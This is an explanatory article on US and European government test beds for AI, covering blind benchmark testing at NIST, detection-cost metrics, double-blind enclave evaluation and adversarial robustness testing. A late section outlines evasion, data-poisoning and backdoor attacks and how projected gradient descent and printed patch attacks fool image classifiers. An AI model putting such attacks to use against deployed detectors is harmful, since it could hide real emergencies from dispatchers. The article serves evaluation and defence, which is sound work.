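# Government test beds for AI: testing performance, robustness and explanations before operational use

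## What a government AI test bed is and what question it answers

A government AI test bed is a controlled facility or software platform, with its own data, tools and procedures, for examining an AI system before a public agency, a utility or a military unit relies on it. In the United States, the main ones belong to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and to the Department of Energy and its laboratories. The term gained an official definition in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined a testbed as a place or other means of putting a technology through "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" to judge what it can do, how usable it is and how well it performs (Federal Register, 2023).

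A government AI test bed is meant to establish whether a system will do a particular job, in a particular place and with particular users, well enough to depend on. A good score from somewhere else does not show this. A 2022 memo from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the example of AI devices that detect a collapsed lung, which US regulators had approved. Researchers found the devices highly accurate at one clinical site but noticeably worse at a second, because the patients there were different.

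In this invented example, a county emergency center is considering buying a model that monitors images from public-safety cameras. When the model detects signs of a fire, a flood or a road accident, it sends an alert to a human dispatcher, with part of the image outlined and a line of text giving the reason. The dispatcher decides whether to send a crew. All figures in the example are also invented, but the task is realistic because public safety is one of three subjects with which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* began testing image-reading models in July 2026. The vendor has shown the county an excellent score, but the county needs to know whether the model would perform as well on the county's cameras, at night and in rain, with a prankster trying to fool it and a tired dispatcher reading the alerts.

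### What a test bed is not

The vendor's score probably comes from a public benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls "essentially a standardized test for AI". Once the questions circulate, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high mark may then reflect familiarity with the test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale therefore withheld the data for DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark it developed with NIST's AI center.

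A traditional benchmark, even a secret one, compares models on a static set of challenges, so only the model changes. The Department of Energy points out in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) that results also depend on the instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the environment the system runs in. A test bed can contain many benchmarks, and it also lets testers change these conditions and run the test again.

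A test bed differs from a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a company try out a new product under supervision, often in the real world, following an agreed plan and sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The company learns which laws apply to it, and the regulator learns whether those laws fit the technology. A test bed produces mainly technical evidence and can operate without a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires national authorities to set up sandboxes, and in June 2026 the Council of the EU announced in *Artificial Intelligence* a postponement of the deadline to August 2, 2027. The invented county might use a sandbox to find out whether it may lawfully run its camera model, but it would still need to find out whether the model can recognize smoke at dusk.

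The Department of Energy also uses the phrase "AI testbeds" for experimental computers. *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes dedicated facilities at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. Researchers use them to compare the performance and energy use of new hardware, such as Cerebras's very large processors or an Intel chip that imitates neurons, so these tests evaluate chips rather than AI models. Teams at the department also use the machines for red teaming, which means organized attempts to find a model's flaws.

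Governments also test AI models for what people could do with them. In August 2026, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Similarly, DualChem measures how much a model helps someone with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Because these tests measure hazard, a model could pass all of them and still be useless to a dispatcher.

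### Performance, attack and explanation

Task performance is how well a system does its assigned job on inputs like those it will meet in use, when nobody is interfering. For the invented county, that means the share of real fires the model detects and the number of false alarms it raises. Adversarial robustness is how well the system keeps working when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. It is defined only relative to a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For example, a system may withstand a teenager with a printed sticker but fail against an intruder with access to the training data.

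A system can do well on performance tests but badly under attack. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023) describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers made small alterations to images of stop signs, and a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into named categories, labeled them as speed-limit signs. Such a classifier could pass a test on ordinary photographs of signs, and the fault would appear when a tester searched for the alteration that triggers it.

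Some writers use "robustness" more broadly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines it as avoiding unacceptably poor performance whatever the inputs or the mission, which covers fog as well as sabotage. Sabotage is worth treating separately because an attacker searches for the model's weakest point, so good average performance in ordinary bad weather can be a poor guide to the worst case.

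The last thing to test is the explanation a system gives its user. "Explainable AI" covers methods meant to help people understand why a model produced a given output. In the dispatcher example, the explanation is the outline on the picture and the line of text. The first check is faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Suppose most of the fires in the training pictures had a fire engine parked beside them. The model might then respond to the engine but outline the smoke, giving the dispatcher a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the alert. The second check is whether the explanation leads to appropriate reliance, which means that people accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A faithful explanation can still fail this check, for instance if dispatchers trust any alert that arrives with a neat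 outline.

### From a test result to a decision

None of these results is itself a reason to put a system into operational use. An assurance case connects the results to that decision. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument. The claims state what must hold for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in use.

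In the invented county, the claim might be that the model alerts the dispatcher to at least 90 of every 100 fires visible on the county's cameras, by day and by night. The evidence might be that it caught 940 of 1,000 fires in a test bed's images. The argument is the reasoning for treating those 1,000 images as representative of the county's own. If nearly all of them came from daytime cameras, the case fails even though the claim is clear and the count is correct. Richard and colleagues think the main danger with AI systems is that testers can satisfy every requirement of the process without anyone examining whether the test results carry over to the field.

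That inference is harder for AI than for most equipment. The Department of Defense gives several reasons, including outputs that testers cannot predict, sensitivity to small changes in the input, the opacity of some models and a complicated dependence on the training data. For example, a model that reads one picture correctly may misread a slightly different one, whereas a bridge that holds ten tons will probably hold nine. Developers also change AI systems often, so a test result may describe a version that no longer exists.

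Different people test a system, evaluate the results and decide whether to field it. In the scheme Richard and colleagues use, testing generates data about a system's behavior under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organization, then weighs that judgment along with need, cost and schedule to decide whether to field the system. A test bed can supply the data and the evaluation, but the county still decides whether to buy the camera model. A county with no other way of spotting remote fires might reasonably accept a weaker model than a county with staffed watchtowers would.

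Testers, especially military ones, also distinguish developmental testing from operational testing. Developmental testing finds and diagnoses faults during development and checks that the system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing covers the whole system with its intended users under realistic conditions. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) describes how the US Air Force has traditionally kept the two stages separate for aircraft. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage. It is cleared for use only after passing both.

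The National Academies concluded that this sequence, which had served the Air Force for about 70 years, does not work for AI. A model needs monitoring and retraining as conditions change, and after each retraining the earlier test results may no longer hold. The sequence ends with a handover to an operational unit, but the Air Force's units had neither the infrastructure nor the trained staff to retrain and recertify a model. The distinction between developmental and operational testing is still useful because the two provide different kinds of evidence. An image test in a NIST laboratory is developmental. It can show that a model misses fires at night, but it can't show that alerts arrive too fast to read, because no dispatcher takes part.

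### Model, agent and deployed system

A tester also has to settle how much of the system to put on the bench. Richard and colleagues separate three nested levels. The model is the trained AI component that interprets inputs and produces outputs. The agent is a model together with memory, tools and a control loop, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. The deployed system is the assembly of agents and human operators in their organization. (A simple product may have no agent in it at all.)

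In the dispatcher example, the model is the part that reads camera images. If the county later let a language model check other cameras, look up past incidents and draft a message to the fire station, the county would have an agent. The deployed system includes the dispatchers, their screens, the shift pattern and the rule about who may ignore an alert.

Evidence from one level does not automatically carry over to the next. An agent uses each output as input to its next step, so an error rate measured on single answers is a poor guide to how often a twenty-step task will go wrong. An agent that keeps memories also changes with use, so it may behave differently in April than it did when tested in March, even if nobody has updated it. In a deployed system, introducing AI changes who decides what and who knows what, and the whole team's performance can change while the technology stays the same.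 Results from testing a model alone therefore leave a wide range of outcomes possible in the dispatch room.

### From the 2022 proposal to the test beds of 2026

The government has long used dedicated test sites. The Air Force set up its test center in 1951 to bring aircraft and missile testing under one organization and reduce accidents, and the Department of Energy has built computing testbeds for decades. The 2022 memo from the Institute for Progress applied the idea to AI that federal agencies buy to serve the public. Agencies were already using AI to identify people likely to qualify for benefits and to answer questions about student loans, but the government had no uniform way to check whether such systems were secure and robust.

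The memo proposed a test bed at NIST for AI ranging from simple rule-based programs to models that learn from data. An agency would first submit an information packet on each model, stating its purpose, who designed it, which data were used to train and test it, where those data came from, what the model used as a proxy for success and which groups of people it would affect. A team including engineers, lawyers, economists and ethicists would then decide, case by case, how to test the model. The memo rejected a uniform set of metrics because AI models differ too much in their uses and effects.

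The resulting report card would give the scores, the test methods and the reasons for choosing them, the ways the model could malfunction, its limitations, its implications for the people affected and advice on monitoring it after deployment. Together, the packet and the report card would record much of what the argument in an assurance case needs, which a score alone leaves out. However, the design requires a new test plan for every model, which is slow and laborious, and results from different plans are hard to compare.

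The next official step had a different emphasis. The 2023 executive order directed NIST to help make testbeds available, and it gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to produce and begin a plan for AI testbeds and evaluation tools. At a minimum, according to the text in the Federal Register, those tools were to assess whether AI could generate outputs that pose nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. That is the hazard question again. Test beds closer to the 2022 idea have since appeared, most of them in 2026:

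- AITE, which NIST (2026) launched in July, runs volunteered models on sequestered data, meaning test data kept from developers so that a model cannot have trained on them.
- Dioptra, a software platform from NIST, lets researchers swap datasets, models, attacks and defenses in and out of repeatable experiments.
- Mjölnir, which the Department of Energy announced in *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), lets utilities and vendors upload energy-sector models and attack them.
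- Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir that the Department of Energy released in July 2026, tests language models and agents in power-system and industrial-control settings.
- The European Commission's four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, launched in 2023, are large sites where technology providers from across Europe can try out AI products in realistic surroundings.

NIST has become a host, as the memo's author wanted, but AITE differs from the proposed packet. Participation in AITE is voluntary, whereas the packet was to be compulsory for agencies. AITE also relies on common data, metrics and scoring, and NIST publishes each model's scores, with their uncertainty, on a leaderboard. This makes models easy to compare, but the purchasing agency still has to work out what a score means for its own case. The program is still small. It opened with three tests and results from a single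 model, and NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. In 2022 the federation's Day One Project had helped run the program that produced the NIST proposal. The paper argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. That is overstated now that NIST offers to act as a neutral host, but it is close to true for the invented county. The county could consult a leaderboard, or upload a model to a platform and attack it, but it would have to write the report card itself.

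## Task performance on data the developer has never seen

A test score is evidence of task performance only if the model has not seen the test questions before, and many models have. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of the 31 models examined. It also cites a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that leaked questions inflate a model's score and that the inflation grows with model size and the amount of leaked material.

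Test questions can leak even if they are never published. An evaluator may send them to a model through the developer's online service, which gives the developer the questions in plain text. The developer can promise not to store them, but Trask and colleagues point out that it could still break that promise by accident.

A developer can raise its published score on a test it has never seen by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that one leading lab tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models, then published the top scorer. One variant would have come out ahead by chance even if all 27 had been equally good.

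Sequestered testing prevents both kinds of leak by moving the model to the data. NIST did this with video before AITE existed. Under its *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* (2019), NIST ran developers' activity-detection systems on hidden video, using its own hardware, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) describes a looser version in which participants received the test videos, ran their systems on their own machines and submitted the outputs for scoring. NIST had used the same test videos in earlier rounds since 2022, so developers had the opportunity and time to tune their systems to them.

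### How AITE runs a blind test

To start a test in AITE, a data provider gives NIST a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access. NIST publishes a test plan that sets out the task, the answer format and the scoring formula, but it does not publish the data. A model provider signs a participation agreement and submits a model that works with NIST's software interface. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, runs each one on the same trials and compares the answers with its reference labels.

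The data provider learns how well leading models perform on its own problem without having to build a test, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others. NIST protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for material that is not secret but that agencies must safeguard. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the agency posts results for all submitted systems and identifies the organizations that submitted them. This makes it harder for a developer to submit many variants of a model and disclose the results of only one.

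NIST plans to expand the program in four phases:

1. In the current phase, it accepts a very limited number of new tests and models while it works out how to cooperate with outsiders.
2. It then accepts a small number, chosen to widen the range of tasks, types of data and evaluation techniques.
3. It accepts a large number and concentrates on scaling up.
4. It continues to grow and adapts the tests to new needs.

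NIST has set no dates for the later phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many organizations take part. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests and how much those tests would matter. The invented county could in principle offer footage from its own cameras, though it might have to wait some time for its turn. A score on that footage would be far more relevant to the county than a score on anyone else's.

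### The first three tests

NIST's three opening tests are intended for large vision language models, which are trained on both images and text. Each test gives the model one or more images and a text prompt, and the model answers in text. In mid-August 2026, *AITE Test Results* listed scores for one entry, "Example Model 1", an open-source model released in fall 2025. NIST created or collected the test data in April 2026, so this model could not have trained on it, but later models could if the data were not kept secret.

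Lower scores are better on every test. The last column, calculated from NIST's formulas, gives the score of a model that ignores the images.

| Test | Trials | Metric | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Score without using the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.222 or less |
| Human genome variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.5 |
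| Public-safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | 0.01 or 1, depending on the scale |

A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap single electrons. Physicists tune it by adjusting voltages and reading a diagram of its electrical response, a slow job that they would like to automate. In NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026), the model sees a patch of such a diagram and gives three probabilities: that the patch shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. For n images, the score is

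C = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (outputᵢⱼ − labelᵢⱼ)² / 3

where i runs over the images and j over the three states. Suppose the right answer is "no dot", which the label records as (1, 0, 0), and the model answers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The squared differences are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and a third of their sum is about 0.047. A model that is certain of the wrong state scores 0.667 on that image. One that answers a third for every state can never score worse than 0.222.

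Example Model 1 scored 0.27, worse than a model that always gives the three states equal probability. It may still have learned something from the diagrams. If the labels are all certain, a model that always puts full confidence in one state would score 0.27 by being wrong about 40% of the time. Random guesses among the three states would be wrong about 67% of the time. The metric penalizes overconfidence, which makes sense if other software will act on the probabilities.

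In the genome test, described in NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), the model receives an image of sequencing data with a list of supposed variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. It must classify the whole list as correct or incorrect. A miss means accepting a list that contains an error, and a false alarm means rejecting a correct one. The score is the average of the two rates, (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

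Example Model 1 did slightly worse than that, and its whole interval lies above 0.5. Reversing every answer would have improved its score to about 0.44. But NIST deliberately picked difficult regions of the genome, so the result is a poor guide to how the model would do on an ordinary stretch of DNA.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

In the public-safety test, the model receives three frames from a video, in order, and outputs yes or no to indicate whether they show evidence of a public-safety event. If there is an event, the frames come from its start, middle and end. A false alarm makes a dispatcher spend time checking footage with no event in it, while a miss means the dispatcher never hears of a real one.

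Testers combine the two in a detection cost:

C = C_miss × P_miss × P_event + C_fa × P_fa × (1 − P_event)

P_miss is the share of events the model fails to report, and P_fa is the share of images with no event on which it raises an alert. P_event is the share of images in actual use that show an event. Somebody has to choose C_miss and C_fa, the weights that reflect how serious one miss and one false alarm are.

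Suppose the invented county's camera model takes a blind test with 300 event images and 2,700 others. It misses 30 events, so P_miss is 10%, and it raises 54 false alarms, so P_fa is 2%. The county decides that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and it expects events in 1% of its images. The cost per image is then

10 × 0.10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0298

Having no detector would mean missing everything, at a cost of 10 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.1. By the county's reckoning, buying the model removes about 70% of that cost.

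By contrast, NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) penalizes a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a miss. It sets the weight for a miss (C_miss) at 1, the weight for a false alarm (C_fa) at 20 and the assumed probability of an event (P_event) at 0.01. The plan gives no reason for this weighting. A possible justification is that an operator with thousands of cameras would soon ignore a detector that often raised false alarms.

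NIST also divides the result by the cost of the best strategy that ignores the images, which in this case is never to alert. The final metric becomes

C_norm = P_miss + β × P_fa, where β = (C_fa / C_miss) × (1 − P_event) / P_event = 20 × 99 = 1,980

A system that never raises an alarm scores exactly 1 on this scale. The invented model scores 0.10 + 1,980 × 0.02 = 39.7. The model looked worthwhile under the county's weights, but with the same answers it now scores about 40 times worse than having no model. A buyer therefore needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately to apply its own weights. NIST's results table gives only the combined figure.

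The one published score, 0.0688, is hard to interpret because the table does not state which scale it uses. If it is the cost before division, a model that never reported an event would score 0.01, and Example Model 1 did nearly seven times worse. If it is the normalized cost, a model that never reported an event would score 1, and Example Model 1 did very well. It would have missed about 7% of events and raised no false alarms, since a single false alarm in a test of 3,000 trials adds at least 1,980 / 3,000 = 0.66 to the score. The normalized cost is the final metric in the test plan, which favors the second reading, but it would be surprising for a model that did worse than a constant answer on the other two tests to raise no false alarms.

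### Rare events and small samples

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of events than real life does, because testers need enough events to measure the miss rate. In the invented test, 270 of the model's 324 alerts (83%) were true. A dispatcher who read that figure would expect most alerts to be true.

If 100 of 10,000 images from the county's cameras show an event, a model with the same error rates catches 90 events and raises 198 false alarms on the other 9,900 images. Of the 288 alerts, 90 are true, or 31%. If events appeared in one image in a thousand, the share would fall to about 4%. The model is no worse than it was in the test, but far more of the images show no event, so it has more chances to raise a false alarm.

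This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate will still be 2% in operation, which may not be true. The rate could be lower, because many images from a real camera show an empty road, which is easier to judge than the awkward scenes testers tend to collect. Headlights in heavy rain could make it higher. The county would have to measure the rate on its own cameras.

Sampling error also makes the miss rate uncertain, since a different set of 300 events would have given a somewhat different rate. For 30 misses in 300, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 7% to 14%. NIST computes its intervals by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new set of trials at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time to see how much it varies.

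The county wanted evidence that the model alerts the dispatcher to at least 90 of every 100 fires, which means a miss rate of no more than 10%. The measured miss rate is exactly 10%, and the interval extends well above that, so this test cannot show whether the model meets the requirement. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many event images, and adding uneventful ones would not help. The uncertainty is greater for rare kinds of event. If 20 of the 300 event images were floods and the model missed two, the miss rate for floods would also be 10%, but the interval would run from about 3% to 30%.

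Even these intervals can be too narrow. If several trials come from the same video, with the same street and the same light, they give the tester less information than the same number of separate scenes would. NIST's plan specifies bootstrapping but not whether the computer redraws single trials or whole videos, and the choice can change the width of the intervals considerably.

NIST's *New Report*, which announces a 2026 publication on statistical methods, criticizes common practice in benchmark reports, including hidden assumptions, confusion between different kinds of performance, and poor estimates of uncertainty. The publication, AI 800-3, estimates accuracy on the wider range of questions that a benchmark is supposed to represent, separately from accuracy on the benchmark itself. To do this, NIST fitted statistical models to the results of 22 leading language models on three popular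 benchmarks. The method also estimates how difficult each question is.

### What a blind score establishes

A clear gap between two models' scores on the same blind AITE test is good evidence that one is better at that task on that data. NIST warns on its questions-and-answers page that users should not expect similar results on new data and tasks, but adds that some generalization might become possible once the program has many datasets.

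The public-safety data show why the warning is needed, since they come from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance. Scripting helps because real emergencies are rare and real footage raises privacy problems. Route Fifty's *NIST tackles video analytics for public safety* (2021) reports that an earlier NIST project on video analysis struggled to find suitable footage because of privacy. But a staged accident may be easier to recognize than a real one, or at least different, and the county's cameras may hang at another height and angle. The model could lose accuracy in the county, as the collapsed-lung devices did at their second site. A blind score also doesn't measure performance under deliberate attack, for which testers use robust accuracy.

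AITE does not involve dispatchers either. Automated tests suit questions with definite, unchanging answers. ExecutiveGov, summarizing NIST's draft AI 800-2, reports that automated benchmarks work less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time, or have a human in the loop. The draft covers how to choose and run a benchmark, and how to analyze and report the results. NIST opened it to public comment until March 31, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

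A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), covers planning a whole assessment, of which a benchmark may be only one part. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It presents a four-stage method for designing tests around an organization's own goals. The organization puts its system through "events", using various "tools", and gathers data on "blocks" related to what it wants to measure. In the invented county, one event might be a blind image test and another a night shift with real dispatchers. NIST took comments until October 6, 2026, and specifically asked to hear from people who use evaluation reports, including procurement specialists.

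### Errors in data that outsiders cannot see

Keeping test data secret makes labelling errors harder to find. Anyone can look through a public benchmark and report a wrong label, but a developer whose model scores poorly on secret data cannot tell whether the model or the label was wrong.

Labeling errors distort results most where a single trial counts for a lot. Suppose an annotator overlooks a wisp of smoke in the public-safety videos and records the scene as uneventful. If a model correctly detects the smoke, its answer is scored as a false alarm. Under NIST's normalized formula, that answer adds at least 0.66 to the model's error score, almost as much as missing two-thirds of all the events.

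A host can have experts inspect the labels in confidence and publish how they did it. NIST's test plans describe such checks to differing degrees. For the quantum dots, an algorithm assigned the labels and four specialists independently inspected every labeled diagram, confirming that they agreed. For the genome images, NIST relied on a method that earlier work had validated, and an expert spot-checked the new data. According to the public-safety plan, human annotators watched and labeled the videos. The plan describes no second check, although a wrong label can do the most damage in this test.

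Another reply is to publish some questions and hide others of the same kind. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this with AILuminate, a benchmark of how AI models respond to hazardous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. Critics can judge the quality of the public prompts but have to trust that the private ones are as good.

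The statistical estimates of question difficulty in AI 800-3 could also help a host find questions whose labels may be wrong, such as those that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right. A person would check those labels first, and nobody outside the host organization would need to see them.

### Double-blind evaluation

Developers also want to keep their model's weights secret, because a competitor could copy these numbers, which training produces. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that usually either the evaluator reveals the questions to the developer or the developer hands the weights to the evaluator. AITE relies on developers to hand over the model, which some will refuse to do. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which neither side had to disclose its secret to the other.

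The method uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud service. It gains the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside. Each party compares it with the fingerprint of the software it expects.
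3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code. Either may black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
4. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the run.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever parties agreed to receive it.

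In the pilot, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content. Both tests examined hazardous output rather than task performance, but the same steps would work for camera images. An earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that coordinated the exchange.

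Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence only that the procedure can run, and they acknowledge its gaps. Google's model depends on proprietary code that the team could not replace with open-source parts in the time available, so nobody could inspect or approve all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The scheme also assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude against a user. In the pilot, Google was the cloud company, owned the model and ran the service that verified the enclave's fingerprint, so an evaluator who distrusted Google would have had good reason to ask for a different host.

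Double-blind evaluation helps only a little with wrong labels. AVERI's staff could read the prompts and the model's responses, so they could check the failures for badly written questions. Google could see neither, and a developer in that position still cannot contest a particular mark. The method does widen the choice of examiner, because a developer that would never send its weights to a small institute may agree to let it run an evaluation inside an enclave. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and on reviewing each other's code.

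## Deliberate attacks on models that classify and predict

Nobody tampers with the images in a blind test, but the invented county also has to consider an arsonist who wants a fire to go unnoticed and a prankster who wants to send crews to fires that don't exist. Both would look for inputs on which the model fails, so a tester has to look for those inputs first.

### What the attacker knows and wants

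The tester first defines the threat model. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* includes this in the first of eight steps for attacking systems that contain a trained model, a method Smith, Martinez and colleagues developed at Sandia National Laboratories. Without a threat model, nobody can tell whether a successful attack matters, because any model that detects fires in images will miss one if the attacker is allowed to paint the whole image black.

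*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) classifies attackers by their knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, and a gray-box attacker knows part of it, such as its design or training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs, or has only samples. NIST has since replaced this draft, but testers still use the terms. CSIAC (2022), a Defense Department information center, gives the example of an enemy who captures a locked device containing a model and can probe it. The county's prankster could get slow black-box access by lighting bonfires and waiting to see whether a fire engine came.

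NIST's *Motivation*, part of the documentation for Dioptra, describes three broad families of attack, following the agency's 2025 taxonomy:

- Evasion attacks change the input to a finished model, either in the digital image or by altering the scene in front of the camera.
- Poisoning attacks change the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Someone might add mislabeled pictures of smoke to a public collection that the vendor downloads. (Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger.)
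- Privacy attacks use a model's answers to work out what went into it. An attacker may copy the model itself, reconstruct training data, or find out whether a particular record was in the training data, such as a picture of a certain resident's house.

Most of the published results from government platforms concern evasion. The usual white-box method is projected gradient descent. For every number in the image, the software calculates whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error. It shifts each number slightly in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any that have passed a set limit, and repeats. The finished image may look unchanged to a person. A patch attack can use the same calculation, but it changes only a small area and can change it by any amount, which produces a garish square that someone could print.

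### Accuracy in the worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that a model handles correctly whatever the attacker does within the threat model. For n test images,

R = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is the right answer, f is the model and Δ is the set of changes the threat model allows. The bracket equals 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. Taking the minimum means an image counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every allowed change. For a model that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, a tester can instead report the largest error that an allowed change can cause.

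Testers cannot try every possible change to an image. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a color image of 224 by 224 pixels can move by up to seven brightness levels either way, each has 15 options. Testers therefore run a few attacks that search for changes causing errors, and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack.

In the invented blind test, the county's model detected 270 of 300 events. Attack A hides 108 of those 270, which leaves 162 (54% of the 300), and attack B hides 90, which leaves 180 (60%). The attacks overlap on 60 events, so together they hide 108 + 90 − 60 = 138, which leaves 132 (44%). The tester should report 44% if the attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image. An attacker who had to choose one attack in advance could reduce detection only to 54%.

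A third attack might hide some of the remaining 132 events but could not bring back any of the 138, so the measured 44% is an upper bound on robust accuracy for these images. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 44%, and adding more test images would not show where in that range it lies.

### Four platforms

Dioptra helps researchers manage the many possible experiments. Five attacks, four defenses, three models and three datasets make 180 combinations. A user can swap one part at a time, and the platform saves a snapshot of the parts and a history of every run so that another tester can repeat the run. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* lists the intended users as developers, buyers, auditors, researchers and red teams.

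The user also chooses what Dioptra measures. NIST's Harold Booth told an advisory board that many metrics exist and warned that users should consider how a security measure fits their own deployment, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022). NIST released the first full version in July 2024 and publishes the code and tutorials. People install Dioptra on their own machines, and whoever runs an experiment keeps the results. The county can therefore use Dioptra to test a vendor's model, but can't look up existing scores there.

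DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defenses protected only against specific attacks chosen beforehand (DARPA, 2019). The program produced Armory, a software test bed for researchers who design defenses. A researcher supplies a model and a defense, and Armory runs them through a scenario with its own dataset, threat model and metrics. Many of its attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library that IBM maintains. Armory reports accuracy with and without the attack and, in some scenarios, how much computation the attack and defense require. Its documentation gives baseline results for simple defenses, which are starting points for researchers, not the best that GARD achieved.

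GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and DARPA passed some of its tools to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), as DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported. CDAO runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of software libraries for military programs, laboratories, companies and universities. According to CDAO's 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, JATIC tests only AI models and started with those that classify images or locate objects in them. Separate guidance covers testing the surrounding system, its users and its missions.

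JATIC users supply a model and a dataset in a standard format and get back scores, which one of the tools turns into PowerPoint reports. IBM made the attack tool, HEART, by adapting its toolbox to military uses such as drones and surveillance. Another tool, by the software company Kitware, simulates how particular sensors affect an image, so it tests how a model handles poor conditions rather than attacks. HEART's code and its tutorials on open datasets are public, but in 2024 access to the full collection required an email address from the military, the government or a federally funded research center.

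The CDAO recently became the Super Intelligence Office, after an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its head said existing programs would continue uninterrupted. However, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office had removed basic details of its priorities and structure from its website.

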